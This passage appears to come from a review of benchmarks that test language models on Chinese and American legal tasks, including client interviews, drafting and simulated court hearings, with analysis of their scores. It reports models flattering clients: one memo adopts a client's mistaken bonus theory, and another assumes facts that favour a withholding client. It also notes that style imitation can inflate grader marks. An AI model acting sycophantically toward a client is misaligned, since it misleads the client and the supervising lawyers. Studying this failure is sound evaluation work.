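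LegalOne's developers, Li, Chen and colleagues, took precautions against the model forgetting its earlier training. They used about 100 billion tokens for the first phase of legal training, 40 per cent of them from general texts. They also included passages that the model could already predict easily, to keep it close to what it had learned before. In a preliminary experiment with a much smaller model, they checked for forgetting by measuring how well it still predicted text from Chinese Wikipedia. But a model could still predict encyclopedia text well after losing the ability to interview a client. The developers also gave less priority to abilities they considered less relevant to law, such as advanced coding.

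A test with instructions unrelated to law could separate these possibilities. If ChatLaw-33B and Anima-33B both had to answer a geography quiz with single letters, a failure by ChatLaw alone would suggest that its later training caused the problem. If both failed, the problem would predate that training.

### Training on conversations

Yue and colleagues provide the clearest before-and-after comparison. They fine-tuned three general models on legal interviews simulated with a system called MASER. It starts with 4,532 civil cases from judgments before 2021, and GPT-4o plays a client, a lawyer and a supervisor.

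The client has a personality, a level of legal knowledge and a tendency to forget details or speak vaguely. The lawyer works through seven topics, from the client's personal details to evidence that might help the other side. The lawyer also has the court's analysis of the real case and the law the court applied. The supervisor checks whether each reply fits the speaker's role and asks for a revision if it doesn't. If a client leaves out a birth date, for instance, the lawyer should notice and ask again. Each interview ends with a complaint.

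The evaluated models learned to predict the lawyer's turns in these interviews. The researchers also collected about 4,000 legal counselling conversations to improve the models' answers to routine questions. The table shows the MILE scores before and after training.

| Base model | Interview before | Interview after | Complaint before | Complaint after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-Chat-7B | 68.4 | 79.3 | 52.8 | 64.9 |
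| InternLM2.5-Chat-7B | 62.8 | 80.4 | 47.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B | 71.4 | 79.0 | 57.8 | 73.7 |

The complaint scores here are plain averages of the seven published components, because the paper's own averages for Baichuan2 and InternLM2.5 don't match them. In the paper's before-and-after comparison of interviews, the scores for Baichuan2 are those listed elsewhere for its 13B version, so the table here uses the 7B version's scores.

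Every component of the complaint score rose for all three models. Two of the models also continued their interviews for longer. InternLM2.5's average rose from 4.3 turns to 8.2, and Qwen2.5's from 6.2 to 8.5. Baichuan2's interviews became slightly shorter because the untrained version tended to repeat greetings instead of ending the conversation.

These results show that fine-tuning a small model on legal material doesn't have to make it worse at legal dialogue. They also make the choice of training data a more likely cause of the specialised models' failures than fine-tuning itself. But the comparison didn't include the same base models trained on a similar quantity of fixed legal questions. If those models had become worse at interviews while the models trained on conversations improved, that would have been strong evidence against static training data.

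The amount and method of training also differed from LegalOne's. Yue and colleagues used fewer than 9,000 conversations and a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model's parameters unchanged. Whatever the training material, this may disturb existing abilities less than LegalOne's further training on 100 billion tokens.

Some of the improvement is probably specific to GPT-4o, which produced the training interviews, played the client in the test and graded the results. A model that had learned to imitate GPT-4o's style could get higher marks without becoming a much better interviewer. When the researchers replaced the simulated client and its supervisor with Qwen2.5-72B, the trained Qwen2.5-7B model's lead over its untrained version fell from 7.6 points to 4.0.

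Much of the progress on complaints came from following the template. Qwen2.5's format score rose from 41.5 to 91.7 after training, which accounts for 45 per cent of its total gain. Its score for collecting evidence also rose, from 34.2 to 54.6. The other two models gained only 2.3 and 0.8 points on evidence. In a complaint for the bakery, those two models would be more likely to put the headings in the right order, but only slightly more likely to list the video of the faulty oven.

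The models were trained and tested on the same kind of task, complaint interviews, but with different cases. Yue and colleagues did not test them in hearings or on fixed legal questions, so the training could have made them worse at either. By the standard that critics of legal-specific models apply, the models might have overfitted to complaint interviews.

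## Can models carry a trial through to judgment?

Legal-specific models rarely reached the end of the simulated hearings run by Jia and colleagues, but large general models struggled too. GPT-4o completed most steps of a civil hearing, but its judgments had little in common with the real ones, and other models hardly ever reached a judgment.

### Six scenarios and three roles

Jia and colleagues call their simulated settings J1-Envs and their scoring system J1-Eval. The final version of the paper appeared at ACL 2026. The 508 cases come from 322 documents, because each of the 93 civil judgments supplies three cases (a complaint, a defence and a hearing).

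| Level | Scenario | Cases | Role of evaluated model | Outcome scores | Process scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions about a legal topic | 98 | Adviser | Yes-or-no and open-ended answers | None |
| 1 | Consultation about an incident | 62 | Adviser | Yes-or-no and open-ended answers | None |
| 2 | Drafting a complaint | 93 | Plaintiff's lawyer | Content | Format |
| 2 | Drafting a defence | 93 | Defendant's lawyer | Content | Format |
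| 3 | Civil hearing | 93 | Judge | Match with the real judgment | Procedure, reasoning, law cited |
| 3 | Criminal trial | 69 | Judge | Charge, sentence and fine | Procedure, reasoning, law cited |

The model's role changes as the tasks get harder, so if it drafts well but does badly in court, the cause could be the length of the hearing, the number of people in it or the job of judging.

In the main tests, GPT-4o plays all the other roles. Clients get a personality built from five standard traits, such as openness and agreeableness. Lawyers and prosecutors get the claims, defence arguments or charges from the real case.

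"Process" is a loose label here, because the reasoning and cited articles it covers both appear in the final judgment. A model grader marks the reasoning by comparing it with the real court's, and a program checks the articles against the real list. A model that conducts a perfect hearing but cites the wrong article therefore loses process marks. Only the procedure score measures how the model ran the hearing.

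The instructions for a civil hearing split the preparation stage into eight steps, each in a separate turn. The judge must check identities, ask about recusal and ask about the consequences of absence twice, once for each side. Because one omission can make a whole stage incomplete, Llama 3.3 70B performed 78.9 per cent of the required actions in civil hearings but completed only 53.8 per cent of the stages. GPT-4o scored 88.2 for actions and 85.8 for stages, which average to its procedure score of 87.0.

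### What the general models scored

The table gives results out of 100 for eight of the 15 general models.

| Model | Civil procedure | Civil judgment | Civil law cited | Criminal procedure | Correct charge | Criminal law cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0 | 28.5 | 13.9 | 49.3 | 60.9 | 27.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 65.8 | 21.2 | 17.5 | 56.9 | 88.4 | 41.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 61.7 | 15.5 | 6.4 | 60.0 | 49.3 | 15.6 |
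| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 50.7 | 81.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.7 | 17.0 | 15.4 | 26.8 | 49.3 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.0 | 12.4 | 7.6 | 42.4 | 76.8 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.0 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 16.9 | 26.1 | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Claude 3.7 had the highest average across all six scenarios, at 56.3, against 54.5 for GPT-4o. Like the ranking by Jia and colleagues, these averages leave out the error in sentences and fines. Without the criminal trials, GPT-4o would be ahead by 57.7 to 53.4.

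The same models were much better at drafting. GPT-4o scored 89.9 for the content of its complaints and 84.8 for its defences. It scored only 58.9 for the format of the complaints, partly because it copied too much of the template. The template has separate lines for individual and company plaintiffs, identified by a note in brackets, and 31 per cent of GPT-4o's complaints still contained the note.

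GPT-4o scored 87.0 for civil procedure and 28.5 for civil judgments, the highest civil judgment score of any model. The two scores are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much worse GPT-4o is at deciding a case than at presiding over one. A model gets full marks for procedure by doing everything on a checklist, but full marks for a judgment only if it matches what one particular court decided, and another competent judge might not reach the same decision.

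Following procedure is less closely linked to accurate judgment than Jia and colleagues conclude. They call it a necessary condition, because models with higher process scores also had higher outcome scores. But Gemma3-27B had the best procedure score in the criminal trials and named the right charge in fewer than half of them, while DeepSeek-V3 followed procedure less well and named the right charge in 76.8 per cent. Across all six scenarios, Qwen3-14B averaged 24.0 for process and Gemma3-27B 43.3, yet their outcome averages were almost the same, at 51.6 and 51.5.

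The prosecutor has the charges from the real case and must read them out. A judge that reaches the end of the trial can often name the correct charge by repeating what it has heard, so the charge score partly measures whether the trial finished.

### A damaged tyre in Zhangjiakou

One hearing that Jia and colleagues publish in full shows what a low judgment score can mean. A driver hit a hole in the road, damaged a tyre and sued the company that maintained the road for 1,300 yuan. GPT-4o, acting as judge, took the parties through their claims, five pieces of evidence and the debate, and offered mediation, which both sides refused. It once failed to specify whom it was addressing, which sent the dialogue into a loop, but it recovered and gave judgment after 32 turns.

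The company argued that the driver might have been speeding or should have avoided the hole. GPT-4o asked the driver's lawyer about exactly this, and the lawyer replied that the hole had appeared too suddenly. GPT-4o then awarded the full 1,300 yuan without discussing the driver's share of the blame. The real court found the driver partly at fault and awarded

1,040 ÷ 1,300 = 80 per cent of the claim.

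GPT-4o had asked the right question but then made no use of it. It also cited the wrong article of the Civil Code and missed the Supreme People's Court's guidance on evidence. These are failures of legal reasoning, while its other faults, such as leaving out the standard order on interest for late payment, are less serious. The size of the reduction is also a matter of judgment, and a court could have defended a reduction of 10 per cent.

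### Why hearings end without a judgment

Jia and colleagues sort failed hearings by four causes:

- *Single-turn collapse.* The judge goes through every stage in one speech.
- *Missing final objective.* The dialogue ends and the judge has given no judgment.
- *Missing addressee.* The judge doesn't say whom it is speaking to.
- *Role omission.* The judge never involves one or more of the participants.

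A missing judgment was the most common cause. This can happen even when the judge could have decided the case well. After each of the judge's turns, the program that runs the hearing looks for a fixed closing phrase. If the phrase is absent, the program looks for a label naming the next speaker and passes the turn to that participant, continuing until the hearing reaches 50 rounds. A judge that keeps asking whether anyone has more to add can therefore run out of rounds before giving its decision.

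The instructions for civil hearings may make this worse. The last step of the mediation stage is to tell the parties that judgment will follow at a later date and close the hearing, but the next step is to give the judgment. A model that closed the hearing and then stopped would have failed because it followed the instructions literally. In the tyre case, GPT-4o skipped the announcement and went straight to its decision.

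The number of turns helps to separate the causes. Qwen3-14B averaged 32.9 turns in civil hearings, nearly as many as GPT-4o's 37.6, but scored 13.0 for procedure, so it talked at length without getting through the required steps. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.2 turns, which points to single-turn collapse. Lack of legal knowledge can't explain why it named the correct charge in only one of 69 criminal trials, because it had the best score of all 17 models, 72.5, on yes-or-no questions about legal topics.

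Jia and colleagues take DeepSeek-R1's results as a sign that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, are limited in complex settings. One early model is weak evidence for that. The turn counts aren't entirely reliable either. InternLM3-8B is reported to have averaged 1.1 turns in civil hearings but scored 31.8 for procedure, which should be impossible if a hearing that consists of a single speech counts as a failure.

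A simple experiment would show how many of these failures are failures of legal reasoning. Whenever a hearing ended without a judgment, researchers could give the model the transcript in a single message and ask it to decide the case. If these judgments were as good as those from completed hearings, the model's trouble would be with running the conversation. If they were much worse, the model had probably lost track of the case as well.

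### Changing the other participants

Jia and colleagues report, based on overall scores, that five models ranked in the same order whether the environment model was GPT-4o or Qwen3-32B. Their published detailed scores for the Qwen3-32B tests, averaged over three runs, don't support this finding.

| Evaluated model | Overall, with GPT-4o | Overall, with Qwen3-32B | Criminal procedure, with GPT-4o | Criminal procedure, with Qwen3-32B |
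|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.1 | 51.5 | 42.4 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.1 | 51.9 | 26.8 | 33.7 |
| InternLM3-8B | 43.7 | 43.6 | 29.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 16.9 | 23.2 |

The overall figures are plain averages of the same 16 scores as before. GPT-4o falls from first place to third, and Qwen3-32B takes the lead. Giving each of the six scenarios equal weight produces the same top three in the second test. The published chart of overall scores may use a different run or a different weighting. (Qwen3-14B's second average is doubtful, because its complaint and defence scores are identical to the decimal, probably through a copying mistake.)

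Nearly all of the change at the top comes from the criminal trials, where GPT-4o fell from first of the five to last on procedure. Chance variation between runs can't explain this drop, since its scores in the three repeats had a standard deviation of only 0.9. Without the criminal trials, GPT-4o would have stayed in first place. In civil hearings, its procedure score slipped from 87.0 to 80.9 and its judgment score from 28.5 to 27.3.

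GPT-4o had the same knowledge of criminal law available in both tests, but its rate of correct charges fell from 60.9 to 28.5 per cent, and its error on sentences and fines rose from 38.5 to 74.2 on a scale where 100 is the worst. DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that unfinished trials may be the reason. It got one charge right in 69 and had an error of 98.6, which is 68 ÷ 69 as a percentage. This fits if a trial with no judgment counts as the largest possible error. GPT-4o's worse scores are therefore what one would expect if most of its criminal trials ended before judgment.

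Jia and colleagues don't explain the fall. Counting the four causes of failure separately for each environment model might explain it. The transcripts would show, for example, whether the prosecutor or defendant played by Qwen3-32B tended to reply in a way that kept GPT-4o asking questions. Until someone checks, a criminal procedure score in J1-Eval applies to the judge and environment models together and shouldn't count as a fixed property of the judge.

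### Did the simulated participants stay in role?

A judge's score means little if the other participants don't stay in role. Jia and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o and seven people with advanced law degrees rate how consistently the simulated participants behaved. The people rated 20 cases per scenario. Their average ratings ranged from 74 to 76 out of 100, whichever model played the roles, while GPT-4o's ranged from 90 to 95.

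The steady human ratings are mildly reassuring, but the detailed results cover only members of the public, plaintiffs and defendants in the four consultation and drafting scenarios. The instructions that Jia and colleagues gave GPT-4o for this check list the same four scenarios and neither of the court scenarios. There are no separate ratings for the prosecutor, the defence lawyer or the accused, although they appear in the trials where changing the environment model mattered most.

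GPT-4o's ratings should also be interpreted with caution. When it played the roles opposite another copy of itself, its summary rating was 94.2, but its four detailed ratings averaged 86.0. In one case, its ratings also differed greatly between evaluated models. It rated its simulated plaintiffs at 90.1 when they talked to GPT-4o and 66.2 when they talked to DeepSeek-V3. Some lawyers may ask questions that push a simulated client out of character.

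### Checking every step

If hearings fail because the judge skips a step or cites the wrong law, a system that checks each step might prevent these failures. In *LawThinker*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built one around Qwen3-32B. The model can search for statutes, similar cases and court procedures, and the system makes it check the result of every search before continuing.

The checks test whether a cited article exists and the model has its content right, whether the article applies to the facts, and whether the model is following the required procedure or document format. Confirmed results go into a memory that the model can consult later in the hearing. The paper gives the example of a man who has paid child support and learns that he is not the father. When asked whether he can reclaim the money, a model without checks answers yes but relies on an article that doesn't apply, so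 marking only the yes-or-no answer would miss the mistake.

A database can confirm what a legal article says. The check on whether it fits the facts is less reliable, because the same model that chose the article makes that judgment, working from a separate set of instructions.

The table compares plain Qwen3-32B with Search-o1, a method that lets the model search but doesn't enforce these checks, and with LawThinker.

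| Score out of 100 | Qwen3-32B alone | With Search-o1 | With LawThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of a defence | 30.8 | 42.7 | 81.4 |
| Civil procedure | 42.5 | 40.6 | 50.3 |
| Civil judgment | 16.7 | 20.5 | 28.5 |
| Criminal procedure | 33.7 | 28.9 | 41.5 |
| Correct charge | 69.6 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

Yang and colleagues report a 24 per cent improvement over the plain model. This is a relative gain. The average score rose by about 12 points, from 46 to 58. How much of the failure went away is easier to see from the marks that the plain model missed:

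share of missing marks recovered = (new score − old score) ÷ (100 − old score)

For civil procedure this gives 7.8 ÷ 57.5, or 14 per cent. The figure is 12 per cent for criminal procedure, 14 per cent for civil judgments and 73 per cent for the format of a defence. Checking works very well on a document with a fixed template but only modestly in court. Even with LawThinker, the model completed just 44.6 per cent of the stages in civil hearings and 33.3 per cent in criminal trials.

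Search alone, as in Search-o1, slightly lowered both procedure scores, so LawThinker's gains on them must come from its checks or its memory. Search-o1 did as well as LawThinker on correct charges, so that improvement doesn't require the checks or the memory. When Yang and colleagues removed only the checks, performance fell in all six scenarios.

The models were better at running the debate than at completing the formalities that come before it. Most of the other methods completed fewer than a quarter of the preparation and investigation stages, but every method completed more than half of the debates.

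### Newer tests, and one model with four sets of scores

Jia and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. J1-Eval results for the large models of 2026 don't seem to be available. LegalWorld includes newer models, but Zuo and colleagues score them as lawyers and leave the judging to the environment model.

The closest thing to an update is *Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning* (2026). Chen, Niu and colleagues ran J1-Eval on five fairly small models, including the recent Qwen3.5-4B. They also tested their own system, TALA, which keeps notes from earlier cases and adapts them to the current one. It checks each speaker's turn against a list of requirements for that role before the turn goes ahead, and the model revises any turn that fails.

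| Model | Civil procedure: alone, with TALA | Civil judgment: alone, with TALA | Criminal procedure: alone, with TALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.8, 56.2 | 6.3, 14.0 | 16.4, 45.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.5, 80.0 | None, 8.7 | 15.0, 72.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0, 85.0 | 5.8, 23.3 | 9.1, 85.4 |

By the same calculation, TALA recovered 81 per cent of the marks that Qwen3-32B had missed for civil procedure, far more than LawThinker did, but only 19 per cent of those it had missed for the civil judgment. With TALA, GLM-4-9B's procedure score rose from almost zero to 80.0, but its judgments still scored 8.7.

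These gains probably overstate how much the judge improved. In this experiment one model plays every role, and TALA checks all of them, so the parties improve too. For example, the rules can require a simulated client to supply missing evidence, which makes the client easier to deal with. The checks are also far from perfect. A separate automatic checker agreed with only 71.7 per cent of those made on the questions about legal topics.

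Chen, Niu and colleagues also tested LawThinker, with erratic results. On Qwen3-32B, it raised the criminal procedure score from 9.1 to 79.8 but lowered the civil procedure score from 21.0 to 19.4 and the share of correct charges from 84.1 to 62.3 per cent. On GLM-4-9B, it scored 72.0 for civil procedure but never produced a judgment that earned any marks.

Qwen3-32B has now been the judge in four versions of the test, without any added system:

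| Tested by | Other roles | Civil procedure | Civil judgment | Criminal procedure | Correct charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-4o | 52.7 | 17.0 | 26.8 | 49.3 |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 42.5 | 16.7 | 33.7 | 69.6 |
| Chen, Niu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 84.1 |

In the last three rows, the same model plays the judge and all the other roles in the same cases, yet the scores differ widely. Chen, Niu and colleagues used a different model as grader, DeepSeek-Flash, which may have marked procedure more harshly. The grader can't explain the differences in the scores for charges, because a program marks those by exact match. The limit on rounds could be part of the reason. Yang and colleagues allowed 50 rounds in a criminal trial, while Jia and colleagues had allowed 35, and the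 higher limit would let more trials reach a judgment. A developer who wants to know whether a 2026 model is better at running a trial would therefore have to test the old and new models with the same participants, grader and limit on rounds.

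## Can models find the facts by questioning a client?

In the hearings run by Jia and colleagues, the judge starts with neutral findings of fact, whereas a lawyer preparing for trial starts with the client's account, which is usually incomplete and sometimes wrong. The lawyer needs to test that account in the interview, before the other side tests it in court.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues give an example from a Chinese work-injury case. A factory worker signed a settlement on the day of leaving hospital for 4,000 yuan, far less than the legal benefits for the injury. The worker believed the agreement was invalid because the factory had applied pressure. The first court treated the agreement as voluntary. The appeal court also rejected the claim that it was invalid, but revoked it as grossly unfair. When the worker signed, nobody had assessed the worker's disability, and the worker didn't know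 that the factory had applied for official recognition of the injury the day before. A few questions about dates would help a lawyer win this case, but a lawyer who argued only that the agreement was invalid could have lost it.

In the researchers' test, Olmo-3-32B-Think interviewed a simulated version of this worker and made that mistake. Its advice focused on invalidity, did not explain why the two dates mattered, and gave the settlement as 40,000 yuan.

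### What people leave out

People without legal training often don't know which facts matter. In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 undergraduates each read the claims and facts of 50 civil cases, for two minutes per case, and then wrote from memory to a legal adviser as if they were the plaintiff. Law students included 86.6 per cent of the details on which the outcome depended. The other students included 68.1 per cent, though they wrote messages nearly as long. Real clients know their own cases much better than someone who has briefly read a summary, but they may also have reasons to hide things.

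The researchers then gave incomplete messages from this exercise to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Only 4 to 7 per cent of the models' replies included a statement that necessary information was missing, while 34 to 41 per cent went straight to predicting the court's decision. In one case, a farmer wanted 4,500 yuan from a neighbour who had taken 500 bundles of cornstalks. The farmer mentioned a document the two had signed after an earlier quarrel over a sheep, but not its contents. Kimi-K2.5's reply stated that the farmer could "absolutely" sue for the full amount, and did not include a question about whether the document gave the neighbour the cornstalks.

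### How DLawBench scores an interview

*DLawBench* explicitly instructs the evaluated model to interview the client and to treat the client's account as belief, not established truth. The test has 264 cases under Chinese law and 197 under American law, all from published court decisions. For each case, legal experts wrote two versions of about 12 facts. The first version describes what the client believes in everyday language, and is given to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which plays the client. The second describes what the court found, and is given only to the graders.

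The two versions conflict on about 69 per cent of the facts. The rate is high partly because the experts chose clients whose position the court had rejected at least in part. DLawBench is therefore a demanding test of whether a model will question a client, but it does not reliably show how the model would treat a client who is mostly right.

The evaluated model receives one opening sentence and the name of the legal system. It can send the client up to ten messages before it must write a memo analysing the case. The experts also listed the questions a competent lawyer would ask and the legal points the memo should cover, about seven of each per case. Model graders then produce five scores:

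- fact coverage = facts the memo mentions ÷ all facts
- inquiry = listed questions the model asked ÷ all listed questions
- fact resolution = facts the memo mentions and treats consistently with the court's findings ÷ all facts
- issue resolution = listed legal points the memo addresses ÷ all listed legal points
- fidelity = 1 − (unsupported claims in the memo ÷ all factual claims in it)

The average of the first two is the score for gathering information, and the average of the next two is the score for legal reasoning.

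A memo gets credit for fact coverage even if it repeats the client's mistaken version of a fact. A model that recorded everything the client believed could therefore score 1 for fact coverage. It would score only about 0.32 for fact resolution, because the client and the court agree on about 32% of the facts.

### What the models missed

GPT-5.5 came first of the 26 models that Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested in the first half of 2026.

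| Model | Fact coverage | Inquiry | Fact resolution | Issue resolution | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.425 | 0.472 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.355 | 0.531 | 0.348 | 0.440 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.766 | 0.360 | 0.504 | 0.331 | 0.418 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.386 | 0.441 | 0.257 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.671 | 0.292 | 0.377 | 0.166 | 0.272 |
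| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.486 | 0.123 | 0.196 | 0.054 | 0.125 |

Subtracting fact resolution from fact coverage gives the share of facts that a model mentioned but got wrong, as distinct from those it missed. GPT-5.5's memos missed 16 per cent of the facts and got another 25 per cent wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7's missed 27 per cent and got 20 per cent wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore had more to gain from asking better questions, and GPT-5.5 from treating the client's answers critically.

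Grok 4.1 Fast mishandled 36 per cent of the facts. It ranked fourth for gathering information but fifteenth for legal reasoning. Across all 26 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.94, partly because low coverage lowers both. A memo can't resolve a fact it doesn't mention.

Some of the inquiry scores are probably too low. In an American case about police who didn't enforce a restraining order, two of the six listed "questions" are to subpoena phone records and to question the officers and dispatchers under oath, which nobody can do while interviewing the client. The simulated client is also told to keep each reply to two or three short sentences, which limits it to about 30 sentences in a whole interview. No human lawyers took the test, so we can't tell how far GPT-5.5's score of 0.576 is from what a good interviewer could achieve.

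The models may also have known some of the American cases already, since the largest group comes from the US Supreme Court. Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested six models, and in American tort cases all six scored higher for legal reasoning than for gathering information (0.720 and 0.610 for GPT-5.5). The models may have recognised the decisions, or the general law may have been enough to settle most of the points. Recognition can't have helped much overall, though, because GPT-5.5's legal reasoning score was lower on American cases (0.512) than on Chinese ones (0.612), and was only 0.231 on American privacy cases.

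### Clients who hold back

Each case runs four times with the same facts and a different kind of client:

- *Cooperative* clients are calm and organised, and provide what the lawyer asks for.
- *Dependent* clients are anxious, defer to the lawyer and wander off the subject.
- *Withdrawn* clients distrust the lawyer, give very short answers and sometimes say that they don't remember.
- *Adversarial* clients interrupt, argue and insist on their own view of the case.

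The models scored lower with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones, especially on gathering information, followed by legal reasoning. Adversarial clients lowered scores much less, probably because a client who argues with the lawyer also reveals a good deal about the case. In the bakery dispute, an angry owner might shout that of course she signed the delivery note, because the driver wouldn't leave until she did. A withdrawn owner might say only that the oven came late.

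Zhang, Shi and colleagues call it a paradox that models do worse with the clients who most need guidance. Human lawyers may do worse with these clients too. To find out whether models are especially weak here, researchers would need to have lawyers interview the same simulated clients and compare how much each group's performance drops.

Three annotators with legal training could at least recognise these styles 96.9 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Each annotator labelled all 280 extracts, reading them in sets of four that covered the same case and included one extract in each style. The extracts came from both early and late in the conversations, so the clients evidently didn't all become helpful in the same way, as LegalWorld's simulated clients tended to. But comparing four extracts side by side is easier than identifying a style from one conversation.

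*LeCoDe*, a Chinese benchmark by Yuan, Song and colleagues (2025), uses 3,696 real consultations between lawyers and clients, taken from livestreams. It tests how well a model collects facts and how good its advice is. The clients describe their problems in their own way, which makes the benchmark a useful check on the language of simulated clients. But people willing to discuss a dispute on a livestream are probably more forthcoming than many clients in a private office. In their comparison of benchmarks, Zhang, Shi and colleagues also note that LeCoDe doesn't separate the client's beliefs from a court's findings. A model could therefore collect every fact a client offers, and the test still wouldn't show whether a court would have accepted the client's account.

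### A well-supported memo on the wrong theory

In one DLawBench interview, Claude Opus 4.6 gathered nearly all the facts and still gave bad advice. The client, who has the dependent style, said that an employer had underpaid their bonus by treating them as an accountant rather than a deputy finance manager. The model asked about the employment contract, the rules on performance pay, changes of position, salary records and the links between two affiliated companies, using eight of its ten turns.

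| Score | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Fact coverage | 0.950 |
| Inquiry | 0.750 |
| Fact resolution | 0.100 |
| Issue resolution | 0 |
| Fidelity | 1.000 |

The case depended on whether the employer had ever promised the bonus. The lawyer needed to find out whether a contract or policy provided for it, whether the amount depended on the job title, and whether the affiliated company that later employed the client was a separate employer. A high figure on the client's pay slip might have reflected only an accounting category.

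Claude instead accepted that the client was entitled to a deputy manager's pay. In its memo, it treated the case as a dispute over unpaid wages and an unauthorised change of position, and presented the pay slip as strong evidence that the employer had acknowledged the debt. It discussed at length how to preserve evidence and whether the claim was still within the time limit. Even a claim brought in time would fail if the employer's lawyer asked where the contract promised a bonus and the client had no answer.

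The perfect fidelity score is consistent with all this. Graders count a claim as supported if its basis appears in the case facts or the conversation, which includes the client's own statements. A memo that repeats a client's mistake can therefore score 1. The score detects invented claims, but a model can be sycophantic towards a client without inventing anything. A supervising lawyer may find the resulting memo harder to catch than one with a false citation, because every statement in it matches the interview notes.

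Kimi-K2.6 made a different mistake with a withdrawn client, who claimed that an online post had violated a child's privacy and reputation. The client avoided saying whether the photograph hid the child's face, whether the post contained identifying details, and what the authorities had found about the child abuse alleged in the post. Kimi assumed answers that favoured the client. Its memo described a recognisable photograph, a real name and a fabricated allegation, and discussed damages. The memo mentioned 82 per cent of the facts but resolved none of them, and its fidelity score fell to 0.777.

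Zhang, Shi and colleagues treat high fact coverage with low fact resolution as a sign of sycophancy, but a model that lacked knowledge of the law on discretionary bonuses could get the same scores. Running the interview again with the employer as the client would be a better test. If Claude then advised that the bonus was discretionary, it had the relevant legal knowledge and had failed to use it when it counted against its first client. If it still missed the point, lack of knowledge would be the better explanation.

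### The same case with all the facts

DLawBench never gives a model the complete facts of a case in one message, so it can't measure the gap that Zhang, Shi and colleagues say it exposes between reasoning from facts already assembled and reasoning after an interview. GPT-5.5 scored 0.562 for legal reasoning, but with a complete file it might have scored 0.6, which would mean that having to interview the client lowered its score only slightly, or 0.9, which would mean a large drop.

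*LexPilot* comes closer to the missing comparison and covers newer models. For each of 432 Chinese civil judgments, the researchers created two consultation transcripts with the same number of turns. One contains the full facts from the plaintiff's side, and the other omits details that the court's decision depended on. The model being tested predicts whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each of the plaintiffs' 657 claims. It predicts first from the incomplete transcript, then from that transcript after asking a simulated client up to three questions, and finally from the complete one.

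The score is a weighted form of kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

score = 1 − (weighted errors made ÷ weighted errors expected by chance)

A score of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting "supported" for a claim that the court dismissed counts four times as much as being one step out. The last column of the table is the share of the lost performance that the model recovered by asking questions:

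share recovered = (score after questions − incomplete score) ÷ (complete score − incomplete score)

| Model | Incomplete | After questions | Complete | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.553 | 32% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.381 | 0.369 | 0.518 | −9% |

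Asking questions helped eight of the ten models, but even the best recovered less than half of what it had lost. On average, the scores after questioning were 24 per cent below those with complete information. (LegalOne-8B, which came last in DLawBench, scored 0.492 on the complete transcripts, slightly ahead of the much larger Kimi-K3.)

One difficulty is deciding when to ask. Claude Opus 5 correctly identified 84 per cent of the incomplete transcripts, but it also asked for more information in 39 per cent of the complete ones. For a client, an unnecessary question is usually better than premature advice. When the researchers required the models to ask, Claude Opus 5 did best, producing at least one useful question in two attempts in 74 per cent of cases. The three leading models did worst when the parties disagreed about an amount of money, perhaps because the relevant figures were scattered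 through the conversation.

The researchers also built some conversations with questions that were certain to bring out the missing facts, and others with questions that were certain to miss them. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 after the useful questions, 0.431 without asking anything, and 0.386 after the irrelevant questions. The other two models in this experiment also scored lower after irrelevant questions than after none. A model that asks the wrong questions may therefore give worse advice than one that answers immediately.

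Claude Opus 5 scored 0.128 lower when it chose its own questions than it did on the complete transcripts. After the useful questions, it still scored 0.089 lower, so about 70 per cent of the gap remained. For each of the other two models, about 63 per cent remained. Failing to find the critical facts may therefore explain less than half of the gap. But the complete transcripts were separate conversations and could have helped in other ways, such as by including background facts or presenting the case more clearly.

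### One difficult answer

The simulated clients in these tests were accurate and cooperative. In a further experiment, the client gave one poor answer. In one version, the client answered a relevant question vaguely at first, then properly if the model asked again. In the other, the client gave an incomplete or mistaken answer and corrected it in the next turn without prompting.

| Model | Cooperative client | Vague at first | Wrong at first |
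|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.518 | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.479 | 0.447 | 0.435 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.428 | 0.402 | 0.388 |

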